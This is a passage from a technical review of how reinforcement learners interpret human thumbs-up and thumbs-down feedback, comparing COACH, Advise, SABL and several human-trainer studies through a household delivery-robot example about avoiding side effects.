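Deep COACH makes this estimate harder. The agent always takes its most probable action instead of sampling, so that its behaviour is easy to follow. Its update also includes a term that keeps the probabilities close to equal, so that a few thumbs-up or thumbs-down signals can change which action is most probable. A robot built this way might give the route that breaks the vase a probability of 0.4 and each of the other routes 0.3, yet break the vase on every delivery. The vase route would then have an advantage of −9.6 relative to the stored policy, but 0 relative to the only behaviour the trainer has seen.

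### Why feedback fades, and what remains

The detour's advantage is +13.8 for the early robot and +0.2 for the later one. It reaches 0 once the robot takes the detour every time, because its average delivery is then a detour. More generally, as the probability of any action approaches 1, V(s) approaches that action's own value, so its advantage approaches 0. When the policy is optimal, every advantage is zero or negative, so the trainer no longer has a reason to press thumbs-up.

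MacGlashan and colleagues note that animal trainers also deliberately give less praise as an animal adopts a good habit. Earlier studies found that people give less feedback as an agent learns, although fatigue would produce the same pattern. Feedback also fell over time in the Deep COACH experiments, but those trainers knew the theory.

A trainer's changing standards can be hard to distinguish from carelessness. *Pref-GUIDE* (2025) found that evaluators gave very different scores to almost identical stretches of behaviour at different moments, and it treats this as evidence that human feedback is inconsistent. The advantage reading would explain such differences only if the agent's policy had changed between the scores.

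COACH treats silence as f = 0, which leaves the policy unchanged. A trainer can stop commenting once the robot has learned the detour, and the robot will keep taking it. This improves on methods in which the weight of human feedback decays and the robot returns to the short routes.

However, the robot has learned a set of route probabilities, not a penalty for the vase. COACH doesn't need a penalty to update the policy and never computes one. The softmax preferences can't be used as the penalty, because they change with every thumbs-up or thumbs-down and depend on the order in which the robot tried the routes.

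This matters when the house changes, for example if someone blocks the hallway. A robot that started out breaking vases will have received thumbs-up for switching to the rug, so its policy will probably favour the rug. Another robot might have learned the detour from its designers' demonstrations, then tried each short route once and got a thumbs-down for both. If each route had the same probability when it got its thumbs-down, this robot's policy will hardly favour one over the other.

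If the detour is lengthened to 12 steps, crossing the rug would be 3 better than the robot's usual behaviour. But a robot that always walks round never gives the trainer a crossing to approve. Each walk round has an advantage of 0 because it is what the robot usually does, so a trainer who judges by advantage gives no feedback.

Agents that learn from a different kind of feedback can also work without a reward function. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) considers people who choose between two short stretches of behaviour and prefer the one that comes closer to the best possible behaviour. An agent can learn the optimal advantage directly from these choices, which is the advantage measured against the best policy instead of the current one. In the original house, the optimal advantage is 0 for the detour, −2 for the rug and −17 for the vase.

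A robot could work out the severities by combining those numbers with its step counts. On their own, the numbers become outdated when the furniture changes. In the house with the 12-step detour, the values are 0 for the rug, −3 for the detour and −15 for the vase, and a robot still using the old numbers would take the wrong route.

### COACH on a TurtleBot

A robot that decides many times a second needs some additions, which MacGlashan and colleagues call Real-time COACH. To allow for the trainer's reaction time, the algorithm assigns each piece of feedback to an action a fixed number of steps back. It also keeps an eligibility trace e, a fading sum of the recent policy gradients:

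e ← λe + ∇π(s, a) / π(s, a), and then θ ← θ + αfe.

The factor λ, between 0 and 1, determines how quickly older actions lose their share of the credit. The algorithm can keep several traces, and the trainer can choose among them. As before, repeated presses count as stronger feedback.

MacGlashan and colleagues tested this on a TurtleBot, a small wheeled robot with a camera, which chose among five actions every 33 milliseconds. A co-author trained it with a game controller that had buttons for +1, +4 and −1. The +1 and −1 buttons used a trace with λ = 0.95, so an action's share halved in a little under half a second. The +4 button used λ = 0.9999, so the share took nearly four minutes to halve and the button could reinforce a whole sequence of actions.

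A thumbs-down on the short trace would mainly discourage the agent's actions just before a vase breaks, and would have little effect on which door it chooses in the kitchen. The controller also had a button for strong praise but none for strong disapproval, although the trainer could press −1 several times.

The robot learned five behaviours involving a pink ball and a cylinder:

- approach the ball when it is far away and back off when it is near;
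- turn away from the ball when it is far and back off when it is near;
- follow the ball;
- go back and forth between the ball and the cylinder;
- go to the cylinder, which the trainer taught by using the ball as a lure.

Each of the five behaviours took less than two minutes to train, including the time to check that it worked. On the same robot, TAMER learned the first three but failed at the last two, which the trainer had built up from simpler behaviours. It also tended to forget earlier lessons, so the trainer had to repeat them.

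To show why, MacGlashan and colleagues set up a case in which rewarding a behaviour made TAMER drop it. The robot was supposed to stay put whenever it saw the ball and move forward when it saw only the cylinder. They taught it to stay by giving many rewards in quick succession, then taught it to move forward for the cylinder. When they showed it both objects, it correctly stayed, but after they gave it a single reward for staying, it moved forward.

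Suppose TAMER predicted rewards of 4 for staying and 3 for moving forward, and corrected half of each error. A reward of 1 for staying would lower that prediction to 2.5, below the prediction for moving forward. In COACH, any positive feedback makes the chosen action more likely.

Disapproval can misfire in the same way. If the trainer presses 20 times for the first broken vase and TAMER comes to predict −20, a single press for the second vase would move the prediction to −10.5, making breaking vases look less bad than before. With COACH, the second press would make the vase route even less likely. But COACH does not preserve the 20 presses as a measure of severity, whereas TAMER's prediction was right until the second press. If the interface allows only one press per action and TAMER keeps a separate entry for each route, every broken vase is labelled −1, so a later press can't weaken the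 prediction in this way.

The study shows that COACH can handle a real camera and fast decisions. But the only trainer knew the algorithm and deliberately gave the kind of feedback it was designed for, so we can't tell from this study how well an owner without training in the method would do.

### Other signals that depend on competence

The idea behind COACH may apply beyond human feedback. In *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, Bahrpeyma (2026) argues that any shaping signal defined relative to the learner's current competence is closer to an advantage than to a fixed reward. This would cover most bonuses an agent derives from its own value estimates, and novelty bonuses, which shrink as a place becomes familiar. Elsewhere in the review, Bahrpeyma says only that the distinction may apply to such signals.

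The more careful version seems right. Advantages average to zero when weighted by how often the agent takes each action, as the early robot's do: 0.8 × (−3.2) + 0.1 × 11.8 + 0.1 × 13.8 = 0. A novelty bonus also fades with experience, but it can be positive for every action, so it need not average to zero.

The argument is stronger when the trainer judges progress, because the meaning of a thumbs-up or thumbs-down then depends on when the trainer gave it. Suppose a side-effect learner treats all this feedback as fixed rewards and penalties. Crossing the rug received one +1 early in training and one −1 later. These average to 0, so the learner assigns no penalty to dirtying the rug.

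## How severe is it if the thumbs-down only says the action was not the best?

On the optimal-action reading, the trainer disapproves of crossing the rug from the robot's first day to its last, because the intended route is the detour however often the robot has been breaking vases. Old labels therefore don't contradict new ones. But the robot also never gets an early thumbs-up for crossing the rug, which on the advantage reading was the evidence that a broken vase is worse than a dirty rug.

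A thumbs-down now means that some other action would have been better. If that action is the detour, then for the rug

−4 − H_rug < −7, so H_rug > 3,

and the same calculation gives H_vase > 3. In both cases the harm exceeds the extra cost of the best alternative, which is 3 steps. Strictly, a single thumbs-down for the rug could also come from a trainer who would rather lose the vase. Once both short routes have a thumbs-down, only the detour can be best, so both harms must exceed 3. The labels don't show by how much, or which harm is larger.

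### How Advise counts thumbs

People press the wrong button or misjudge what they see, so an agent should not rule out an action after one thumbs-down. Advise, which Griffith, Subramanian and colleagues introduced in *Policy Shaping* in 2013, handles this with probabilities. For every state and action it keeps a count Δ, the number of thumbs-ups minus the number of thumbs-downs. The trainer's reliability C is the probability that a thumb agrees with the trainer's intended policy. The probability that the action is optimal is then

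C^Δ / (C^Δ + (1 − C)^Δ).

Without any feedback, Δ is 0 and the probability is 0.5. Each thumbs-up multiplies the odds by C/(1 − C), and each thumbs-down divides them by the same factor. For a trainer who is right 80% of the time, the factor is 4, so one thumbs-down for the vase route lowers its probability of being optimal to 0.2, two lower it to about 0.059, and three to about 0.015.

The same three numbers apply to the rug. Repeated disapproval makes the robot more certain that a route is wrong, but the route may be wrong by 2 steps or by 17.

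The certainty may also be too high, because the formula assumes that a trainer's errors are independent. Cederborg, Grover and colleagues (2015) point out in *Policy Shaping With Human Teachers* that someone who misjudges an action once may well misjudge it again. If the trainer wrongly believes that the hallway floor is wet, three thumbs-downs for the detour are hardly better evidence than one.

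### Combining the count with the task reward

Advise works alongside an ordinary reinforcement learner, which estimates from the task reward how likely each action is to be the best. Advise multiplies these probabilities by the ones from the trainer's labels, then rescales the products so that they add up to 1.

Ignoring the rug, suppose the robot has learned from its task reward to take the vase route with probability 0.9 and the detour with probability 0.1. After one thumbs-down for the vase route, the products are 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.18 and 0.1 × 0.5 = 0.05, so the robot still takes that route with probability 0.18/0.23, or about 0.78. After three thumbs-downs, this probability falls to about 0.22.

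These figures treat each route separately, as Cederborg and colleagues do. In their experiments, Griffith and colleagues assume that the trainer has exactly one best action in mind, so a thumbs-down for one route also counts in favour of the others. The probability of taking the vase route is then about 0.69 after one thumbs-down and 0.12 after three. Under either assumption, if a robot had learned to cross the rug with probability 0.9, thumbs-downs for the rug would lower that probability by the same amounts.

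Multiplying probabilities is the right way to combine independent evidence about the same question, but for side effects, the task reward and the trainer's feedback are evidence about different questions. The vase route is better than the detour by the task reward but worse by the trainer's values. As the robot gains experience, it becomes surer of the step counts, and the trainer needs more thumbs-downs to outweigh that certainty. The number needed depends on how well the robot knows the floor plan, not on how much the trainer likes the vase. At a task-reward probability of 0.9 for the vase route, three thumbs-downs make the detour more likely. At 0.999 it takes six, and three more vases may break in the meantime.

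Griffith and colleagues had stressed that Advise uses labels directly instead of converting them into rewards or values. A reviewer for NIPS, the machine learning conference where the paper appeared, objected that subtracting the number of "wrong" labels from the number of "right" ones turns them into values after all. The comments are on NIPS's *Policy Shaping* page. Griffith and colleagues agreed in their reply that this difference, Δ, is a value of a kind, but said it only serves to estimate how likely an action is to be right. Advise never treats it as a utility or mixes it with the utilities inside the learner.

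Some algebra helps to settle this. Suppose the learner uses a softmax with preferences Q/τ, where the temperature τ determines how much it explores. In the version with one best action, multiplying by the trainer's labels gives probabilities proportional to

exp( (Q + τ · Δ · ln(C/(1 − C))) / τ ).

Each thumbs-up or thumbs-down therefore has the same effect on the choice as adding τ · ln(C/(1 − C)) to the action's value or subtracting it, respectively. With C = 0.8 and τ = 1.5, the temperature that Cederborg and colleagues used, a thumbs-down lowers the value by about 2.1 steps. Two of them outweigh the detour's 3 extra steps, and ten would come close to the vase's true severity of 20.

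The reviewer was therefore right about the arithmetic, but the reply is also right that this number is not a utility. Using it as a penalty would be a serious mistake, because it grows with every accident and depends on the trainer's reliability. If that reliability rose from 0.8 to 0.95, the number would more than double, to 4.4 steps per thumb, even though the vase would be no more valuable.

Another reviewer asked about trainers who teach by successive approximation. Someone teaching a rat to pull a chain, for example, first rewards it for going near the chain and later stops rewarding that. Griffith and colleagues answered that the early labels would guide exploration and the agent would then learn the proper behaviour from its environment. That works if the environment rewards the rat for pulling the chain. The delivery robot's environment rewards short routes, so the same process would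 lead it back to the vase.

### Tests with simulated and human trainers

Griffith and colleagues tested Advise on small versions of two arcade games. Pac-Man had to eat two pellets on a 5 × 5 grid while avoiding a ghost, and a frog had to cross a 4 × 4 grid with two cars and two water hazards. Winning added 500 points, losing subtracted 500 and each step subtracted 1. The trainer was a program with access to the best action in every state, so the researchers could vary how often it gave feedback and how often that feedback was right.

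The table gives the gain in total reward over 300 games, compared with the same learner without feedback, as a share of the maximum possible. Each cell has Pac-Man first and Frogger second. Action biasing adds the feedback to the action values, and reward shaping adds it to the reward. (The published table swaps the settings of two conditions, and the rows here follow the paper's text.)

| Simulated trainer | Advise | Action biasing | Reward shaping |
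|---|---|---|---|
| Always comments, always right | 0.77, 0.45 | 0.58, 0.16 | 0.54, 0.11 |
| Comments on 10% of actions, always right | 0.21, 0.16 | 0.16, 0.04 | 0.14, 0.03 |
| Comments on 50% of actions, right 80% of the time | 0.13, 0.22 | 0.25, 0.09 | 0.17, 0.05 |
| Always comments, right 55% of the time | −0.01, 0.02 | −0.33, 0.05 | −0.47, 0.00 |

Advise had the highest score in most of these conditions and did almost no damage when the labels were close to random, because at C = 0.55 it gives them almost no weight. It also needs only one setting, the estimate of C. In a larger Frogger world with 33,360 labelled states, Advise still helped, while the other methods had almost no effect until someone retuned them.

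A wrong estimate of C matters less than one might expect. When the true value was 0.8, an estimate of 0.55 wasted most of the feedback, while an estimate of 1.0 sped up learning in both games. Griffith and colleagues warn that, in general, overestimating C can lead to a worse policy. At C = 1, a single thumbs-down permanently rules out the vase route, but a single mistaken one would also permanently rule out the detour.

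These games are an easy case for policy labels because the score already includes the 500 points lost when the ghost catches Pac-Man. The trainer only has to say which move is right, and the score determines how severe a mistake is. The delivery robot's task reward includes no such penalty for damage to the vase.

Cederborg and colleagues repeated the Pac-Man test with 26 people, who labelled moves in recorded games as correct or bad. On the harder of two boards, the agent averaged 354 points without a teacher, 372 with a simulated teacher and 413 with human teachers. The simulated teacher knew a single winning strategy and disapproved of moves that belonged to other winning strategies. Real people seem to have approved of any good move. This helped the agent, but a person's thumbs-up may therefore mean only that an action was good enough. Such a trainer might accept a rug crossing that is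 2 steps worse than the detour.

### Several trainers

A household usually has more than one person, and Advise needs an estimate of each person's reliability. *Active Query Selection for Crowd-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Erskine, Yamagata and Santos-Rodríguez, 2025) extends Advise to a crowd of trainers. Its method alternates between using the trainers' estimated reliability to estimate which actions are optimal and using the actions that seem optimal to update each trainer's estimated reliability.

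Their four simulated trainers had reliabilities of 0.9, 0.8, 0.6 and 0.3. If the robot knew these values and the first three trainers gave the vase route a thumbs-down, the probability that the route was optimal would fall from 0.5 to about 0.018. A thumbs-down from the fourth would raise it to about 0.041, because feedback from a trainer who is wrong 70% of the time is evidence for the opposite.

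After each episode, the method also requests labels for the actions in that episode whose optimality is most uncertain. In Pac-Man, the area under the learning curve was 547 without feedback, 632 with labels on random actions and 661 with labels on uncertain ones. In a type 1 diabetes simulator, the agent had to give insulin at the right times. The share of time a simulated adult had a healthy blood glucose level rose from 60.6% without feedback to 80.4% with labels on random actions and 88.6% with labels on uncertain ones. All of the trainers were simulated. The learner also stores a separate value for each state and action, which would not scale to a robot with a camera.

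In the delivery example, choosing questions this way would hinder learning about severity. After a few thumbs-downs, the robot is nearly certain that the vase route is not optimal, so it stops asking about that route. The method also makes no allowance for different tastes, because it assumes that whether an action is optimal is the same for everyone. A housemate who considers a dirty rug only as bad as 1 extra step would approve of the crossing every time. The robot would treat this as unreliability and give less weight to all of the housemate's labels, including those about the vase.

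### Silence as evidence

Advise learns nothing when the trainer doesn't respond, and the teachers in the study by Cederborg and colleagues were silent about 30% of the time. Loftin, MacGlashan and colleagues, in *A Strategy-Aware Technique for Learning Behaviors from Discrete Human Feedback*, treat silence as evidence too. Their algorithm SABL (Strategy-Aware Bayesian Learning) assumes that the trainer first judges whether the action was the intended one, with a probability of error ε. After an action that seems right, the trainer stays silent with probability μ⁺ and otherwise gives a thumbs-up. After one that seems wrong, the trainer stays silent with probability μ⁻ and otherwise gives a thumbs-down. The probability of silence is therefore

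- (1 − ε)μ⁺ + εμ⁻ if the action was right,
- εμ⁺ + (1 − ε)μ⁻ if it was wrong.

Suppose the robot breaks the vase and hears nothing. SABL starts by giving the three routes equal probabilities of 1/3. With ε = 0.05 and the values of μ from one of the experiments, a single silence changes the probability that the vase route is the intended one as follows:

| Trainer's habit | μ⁺ | μ⁻ | Vase route after one silence |
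|---|---|---|---|
| Mostly gives thumbs-ups | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.08 |
| Gives both | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.33 |
| Mostly gives thumbs-downs | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.75 |

An explicit thumbs-down would lower the probability to about 0.03, and silence from someone who normally praises good work lowers it nearly as much. But if the person only ever complains, silence suggests that breaking the vase was fine.

The robot therefore has to account for how the trainer tends to give feedback. Loftin and colleagues had volunteers train a virtual dog to chase rats away from a field. In 125 of 227 training sessions people mostly gave thumbs-ups, in 93 they gave both, and in only 6 they mostly gave thumbs-downs. Many of these volunteers were dog trainers, who often work with rewards alone. Loftin, Peng and colleagues (2015), in *Learning behaviors via human-delivered discrete feedback*, also recruited paid participants online,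 who gave both kinds of feedback in 85% of their sessions with the same virtual dog.

I-SABL, an extension of SABL, infers the trainer's feedback habit from situations in which it has already learned the right action. In one of the volunteer studies, I-SABL learned the complete task in 50% of sessions, compared with 23% for SABL, which assumed that trainers give both kinds of feedback. Assuming the opposite of the trainer's true habit is much worse. In a simulation in which the trainer mostly praised but SABL was set to assume mostly complaints, SABL failed to learn the right policy in most runs.

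The model does not account for trainers who stay silent because they did not see the accident. Suppose a robot breaks three vases while its owner is at work. If it assumes that this owner gives feedback only to complain, the three silences raise its estimated probability that the vase route is the intended one to 0.99. A robot that uses silence as evidence should at least check whether the trainer was watching.

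SABL also does not represent severity. Loftin and colleagues describe one action as "more likely to be the correct action" than another, not as more "correct". The algorithm uses only the last signal after each action, so pressing the button 20 times for a broken vase has the same effect as pressing it once. The researchers consider giving stronger feedback more weight, but they would interpret it as a sign that the trainer is more certain.

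One of their simulations resembles a side-effect problem. The agent had to navigate a 15 × 15 grid with two types of obstacle, which it could enter but might have to avoid. It considered 192 possible reward functions, one for each combination of 48 goals and four rules (avoid both types, only the first, only the second, or neither). The agent could learn from the trainer's labels which types to avoid, but not how large the penalty should be, because the designers had fixed it at −100 for each.

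If a delivery robot could only choose between a penalty of 100 and no penalty, it could not represent the preferences of a trainer who wants the 7-step detour but not the 12-step one.

The frequency of thumbs-downs might still contain some information about degree. He, Chen and An (2020), in *Learning Behaviors with Uncertain Human Feedback*, criticise earlier models for treating all non-optimal actions alike. In their model, the probability of a thumbs-down rises with the distance between the agent's action and the trainer's preferred one. For a trainer who always objects to the worst actions, it is roughly

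1 − exp(−d²/(2σ²)),

where d is the distance and σ is the trainer's tolerance. Their distances are between positions on a line, such as the points a virtual dog can run to. If we replace them with the trainer's loss compared with the detour, d is 2 for the rug and 17 for the vase. At σ = 5, the trainer would object to about 8% of rug crossings and to more than 99% of broken vases.

A robot could then tell the two accidents apart, but only by repeating each one many times. The formula also levels off, so breaking a vase ten times as precious would get a thumbs-down about as often. A trainer who knows exactly which route is best, and always says so, would give no information about severity.

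### When the detour is blocked

Now suppose someone blocks the hallway. Crossing the rug becomes the best action, so the trainer gives it a thumbs-up, although its harm is still 5.

This thumbs-up implies that the vase is worse than the rug (H_rug < H_vase). Together with the earlier labels, it also implies that both harms exceed 3, but the trainer would have given the same labels if H_rug and H_vase had been 500 and 501. The threshold of 3 depends on the length of the detour, so labels from many situations with different detours could narrow the range of possible values for each harm.

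A trainer can approve of a harmful action even in the original house, where the hallway isn't blocked. Once the robot has taken its first step on the rug, the trainer's total penalty for steps and dirt is at most about 6.3 if the robot goes straight on, and at least 8 if it turns back and takes the detour. A trainer who labels single steps would therefore object to the first step on the rug but approve of the other two, which dirty it just as much.

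Advise stores labels by state, so if the robot's description of the state includes the hallway, the blocked house is a new state with no labels. Both routes take 4 steps, so on its first delivery there the robot is as likely to break the vase as to cross the rug. A penalty for breaking the vase would have carried over to the new state.

If the description leaves out the hallway, the old labels still apply, so a robot with three thumbs-downs for the rug and one for the vase would choose the vase about 93% of the time. The mixed labels also cause errors after the hallway reopens. If the rug got one thumbs-down before the blockage and three thumbs-ups during it, its net count is +2, and Advise still gives crossing it a 0.94 probability of being optimal.

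A learner would make a similar mistake if it kept a penalty function but took each thumbs-up to mean that the action was harmless. It would set the rug's penalty to 0 during the blockage. After the hallway reopened, the rug route would score −4 and the detour −7, so the robot would keep dirtying the rug.

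## Which reading fits the feedback people give?

No single reading fits all the feedback people give. Their feedback on an action depends on how the learner behaved before, as the advantage reading requires. But people also scold a learner for repeating its usual mistake, even though repeating it has an advantage of 0. Some people seem to label each action as right or wrong, and others object mainly when the learner enters a forbidden area. Hardly anyone gives feedback that an agent could safely add up as reward.

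### The same step from three different dogs

For the experiment behind COACH, MacGlashan and colleagues recruited participants through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small paid tasks. They asked participants to train a virtual dog to walk to a yellow goal as fast as possible without stepping on green cells. They told each participant that earlier training had left the dog "bad", "alright" or "good" at this, and showed examples of all three. A bad dog walked straight through the green cells, an alright dog avoided them but took a longer route than necessary, and a good dog took the shortest route that avoided them.

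Participants rated every step with a slider. Its labels ran from a mild electric shock and scolding, through "Do Nothing" in the middle, to praise and treats. The researchers coded the answers from −50 to 50. A script controlled the dog for all three rounds of training. In the first two rounds, the dog's performance was bad, alright or good, depending on the participant's group. In the third round, every dog took the alright route, and the researchers compared the ratings of its first step.

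| Dog's earlier behaviour | Mean rating | Median | Standard deviation | Expected on the advantage reading | Expected on the optimal-action reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bad | +9.8 | +24 | 22.2 | Positive | Negative |
| Alright | −18.3 | −23.5 | 24.6 | Zero | Negative |
| Good | −10.8 | −18 | 20.7 | Negative | Negative |

On the reward reading, all three groups should give the step the same rating, because it has the same effect each time. The bad group's ratings contradict both this and the optimal-action reading. They were above zero (p < 0.05, one-sided) and higher than those of either other group (p < 0.01 for both comparisons). The medians suggest that thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback would have differed too, since at least half of the bad group rated the step positively and at least half of each of the other two groups rated it negatively.

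The advantage reading fits the bad and good groups but not the alright group. The alright dog repeated what it had done twice before, so a trainer who compared it with its current behaviour would have chosen "Do Nothing". But this group gave the lowest average rating, which was below zero (p < 0.01), although not detectably lower than the good group's. Perhaps these participants expected some progress after two rounds of training. COACH could still learn from such a trainer, because it tolerates any offset that is the same for all actions in a state. But an agent that takes a thumbs-down to mean worse than its average would draw the wrong conclusion about the harm.

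The ratings also varied widely within each group. In the bad group the mean is well below the median, so some participants must have rated the step much lower than most did. A single thumbs-down is therefore weak evidence about which comparison the owner has in mind. MacGlashan and colleagues don't report how many people took part.

For side effects, the most important result is that two groups disapproved of a step on a route that avoided every forbidden cell. The route's only fault was that it was slow. The same can happen to the delivery robot in the house with the 12-step detour, where the trainer values the detour at −12 and the rug route at −9. If the robot usually crosses the rug and one day takes the detour, a trainer who judges by advantage gives it a thumbs-down, even though it has damaged nothing. That trainer would give the same detour a thumbs-up if the robot usually broke vases.

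Suppose the robot already has a thumbs-down for each short route from the original house, and its learner treats every thumbs-down as damage with a penalty p. Both short routes now score −4 − p and the detour scores −12 − p. Moving the furniture back only raises the detour to −7 − p. All the routes carry the same penalty, so the robot never takes the harmless route, however large p is.

### Praise that a learner should not add up

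*People Teach With Rewards and Punishments as Communication, Not Reinforcements* (Ho, Cushman and colleagues, 2019) reports experiments on what kind of learner people have in mind when they reward and punish. The experiments tested whether teachers use feedback as an incentive for a learner that collects reward or as a signal of which actions are correct.

To tell these apart, they looked for positive circuits, the loops Knox and Stone had found in their trainers' feedback. A teacher who expects the learner to add up rewards should avoid such loops, while one who only marks correct steps may easily create them.

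The task was to teach a virtual dog to follow a path to a house. On a grid of nine tiles, the dog had to go up two tiles and right two without entering the four garden tiles. In the first experiment, 39 people each rated one move by each of 24 dogs, so no dog had a history. They again used a slider from an electric shock to treats, here coded from −1 to 1.

Ho and colleagues also asked participants which sequences of rewards and punishments a dog would like overall. Judging by their answers, 36 of the 39 had created at least one loop that they thought a dog would enjoy. A six-step loop that followed part of the path and returned through the garden earned +1.20 on average.

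When Ho and colleagues grouped the participants by their pattern of feedback, two large groups emerged:

- Fifteen people rewarded correct moves and punished incorrect ones, much as the optimal-action reading assumes.
- Sixteen people rewarded moves onto the path, even in the wrong direction, and punished moves into the garden.

The remaining eight fell into several small groups. The second large group's feedback would help a side-effect learner, because its disapproval mostly marks the area that the dog should stay out of. If these people trained the delivery robot the same way, they would object when it was on the rug but not when it took a pointless step back in the hallway, whereas the first group would object to both. Ho and colleagues had not predicted the second pattern, and they suggest that these teachers may have wanted to teach "stay on the path" before the whole route. Their feedback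 resembles that of the human Pac-Man teachers in Cederborg and colleagues' study, who seem to have approved of any good move.

This experiment cannot distinguish the advantage reading from the optimal-action reading, because every move came from a new dog. Even a trainer who normally judges improvement has to use another standard when there is no usual behaviour to compare a move with.

The wording of the scale made no detectable difference. In a follow-up, 40 people used a scale with physical rewards and punishments (shock, tap, rub, biscuit) and 40 used one with only scolding and praise. In the first group, 36 people created a loop with positive feedback, as did 35 in the second, and the groups' numerical ratings did not differ significantly. In the experiments in *Punishment: Incentive or Communication?*, people likewise expected punishments that carried a message but imposed no loss on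 the offender to work as well as punishments that imposed one. People may therefore expect a thumbs-down to work as a punishment even though the robot loses nothing.

### Teachers who don't adapt

A teacher might create such a loop by mistake and correct it once the dog starts to exploit it. To test this, Ho and colleagues had people train dogs that actually learned from the feedback. Each of three experiments had 180 participants, and each participant trained one learner for ten simulated days, giving feedback with five buttons instead of the slider. Four of the six learning algorithms maximised reward, and the other two treated feedback as evidence about which actions were correct.

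People could teach the whole task to the learners that treated feedback as evidence. The reward maximisers often walked back and forth on the path to collect praise instead of entering the house. Their teachers did not reduce praise for correct steps along the way more than the other teachers did. In one experiment, teachers gave slightly more of this praise to the reward maximisers that planned ahead, which were the best at exploiting it.

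Knox and Stone, by contrast, found that most trainers gave more punishment than reward when the agent looked far ahead. The two findings are compatible. Knox and Stone counted all feedback, and an agent that wanders gives its trainer more to punish. Ho and colleagues looked at feedback on correct steps, which people kept praising.

The third experiment resembled the rug problem. The learner was a four-year-old boy called Alex who tracked mud into the house, and participants had to teach him to reach the bathroom along the wooden floor without stepping on a white carpet. The results followed the same pattern.

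In the first and third experiments, the reward maximisers learned to stay on the path or the wooden floor about as well as the other learners. In the second, people also managed to teach them this, although the learners that used feedback as evidence learned it almost perfectly. So the feedback could keep a learner away from the damage even when the learner misinterpreted the feedback. But the reward maximisers failed to learn to finish the job. A delivery robot already has a task reward for finishing, although enough praise could still outweigh it.

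How people would teach such a robot remains open, because the learners in these experiments had no rewards besides the teacher's feedback. Ho and colleagues leave combining feedback with other rewards to future work. They also caution that the two uses of feedback can coincide or mix. If the task is to press one lever once, for example, praise for pressing it works equally well as an incentive and as a signal.

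### Does praise fade because the learner improves?

If the advantage reading is right, praise will fade during training, but it will also fade if people get tired of giving feedback. MacGlashan and colleagues report that an online chat-room agent that learned from its users had trouble with dwindling feedback, which either explanation could account for.

In another pair of experiments, Ho and colleagues measured how praise changes as a single dog improves. The dog followed a script, but the participants believed they were teaching it. In the first experiment, 37 people watched the dog improve over several days and perform perfectly on days 6 and 7. Their praise for correct steps before the last one fell by about 0.03 per day on the scale from −1 to 1, but was still about 0.65 on day 8.

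The second version had 41 participants and seven perfect days in a row. Praise fell somewhat faster, by about 0.05 per day, to about 0.43 on day 12. At that rate it would have taken another nine days to reach zero.

Neither reading fits this decline in praise well. Under the advantage reading, praise should have disappeared once the dog was reliably perfect, and under the optimal-action reading it should not have fallen at all. Thumbs-up or thumbs-down feedback would have hidden most of the decline, because ratings of 0.43 and 0.9 both become a thumbs-up.

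Fatigue could explain at least part of the fall. The slider started at "doing nothing" for each step, so a participant tired of dragging it would have given ratings closer to zero. Letting the dog get worse again could separate the two explanations, because a trainer who judges by advantage should then praise correct steps more, while a tired one should not. The second version ended with a relapse on day 13, but the analysis of praise covers only days 2 to 12.

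The three-dog experiment is better evidence that fatigue isn't the whole explanation. Fatigue may make people respond less often or less strongly, but it doesn't explain why one group approved of a step that the others disapproved of, when all participants rated it at the start of the third round. Judging by advantage is also easier than it may seem. In the first version of the improving-dog experiment, participants rated the dog's ability each day, and their ratings had an average correlation of 0.95 with its true ability. Their ratings of its day-to-day improvement were less accurate, with a correlation of 0.44. The advantage reading mainly requires the trainer to know how the learner currently behaves, which is closer to judging ability than to judging improvement.

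These studies are not fully independent. *Teaching with Rewards and Punishments* (Ho, Littman and colleagues, 2015) had already reported early versions of the separate-moves experiment and the first improving-dog experiment. MacGlashan and colleagues cite it as evidence that feedback tapers, and Ho and Littman also co-wrote the COACH paper. But other researchers also suspected that feedback changes over time. Knox and Stone think a model of human feedback should give more weight to recent samples, because a trainer's standards probably change during a session. This helps an agent keep up with its trainer, but it discounts early feedback, which on the advantage reading contains some of the best evidence about which kind of damage is worse.

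### Thumbs from people who are busy

Participants in the teaching experiments only had to watch and rate, whereas the owner of a household robot has other things to do. Coroiu, Vogt and colleagues (2026) studied a situation closer to the owner's in *A Scoping Review and Experimental Study on Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. In virtual reality, 44 employees of a German research institute sorted crates in a workshop while a robot brought new crates and took the sorted ones away. Participants answered the pop-up question "Did the robot keep sufficient distance to other actors?" with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down.

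Twenty-three participants could open the pop-up whenever they liked. The other 21 got a prompt for every third crate that went to the conveyor belt. After a session of up to 15 minutes, everyone filled in a questionnaire about how safe they had felt.

| | Opened the pop-up themselves | Answered prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Average number of answers | 5.2 | 9.2 |
| Average share of thumbs-ups | 78% | 93% |

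Thumbs that people gave unprompted were more closely related to how safe they had felt than thumbs they gave when prompted. The researchers' statistical model put the difference in the strength of this relationship at 1.0, with a 95% credible interval from 0.13 to 1.9. They also measured how close the robot had come to a collision in the five seconds before each answer. There was only weak evidence that unprompted thumbs were more strongly related to danger to the participant (0.16, with an interval from −0.01 to 0.35), and there was no such difference for danger to the other robots.

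Prompts yielded almost twice as many answers without a detectable increase in mental workload, but asking more often did not help if people answered "yes" nearly every time. Coroiu and colleagues suggest two reasons for the frequent approval. The prompts appeared just as the robot completed a task, which may have made people more approving. The robot also stopped automatically within a metre of anyone, so its distance was always "sufficient" in the sense that it never hit anyone. A household robot that asks for a thumbs-up or thumbs-down after each delivery might likewise get approval for bringing the cup, even if it dirtied the rug on the way.

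The study doesn't show which of the three readings fits. The robot followed fixed navigation software, so participants never saw it get better or worse. Participants were also asked specifically about distance, so a thumbs-down was supposed to concern that, whatever they thought of the robot's speed. Without such a question, the owner's thumbs-down could be about the damage, the delay or both.

There is little other evidence from people working with robots. Coroiu and colleagues reviewed 20 studies from 2020 to 2025 in which robots learned from human feedback and the researchers also measured effects on the people. Only one measured how safe people felt, and many of the experiments were pilots with fewer than 25 participants.

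### What the strength of a rating reflects

The dog experiments used sliders, so their results may not carry over to thumbs, though the difference seems fairly small for the sign of the feedback. In the first experiment by Ho and colleagues, 79% of the ratings were very close to one of the slider's five labels, as if people were choosing from a short list. When the researchers replaced the slider with five buttons, teachers still created loops that a reward maximiser could exploit. But five buttons still let people choose between mild and strong disapproval, or do nothing, and someone with only two may use the thumbs-down less often, or only for the worst cases.

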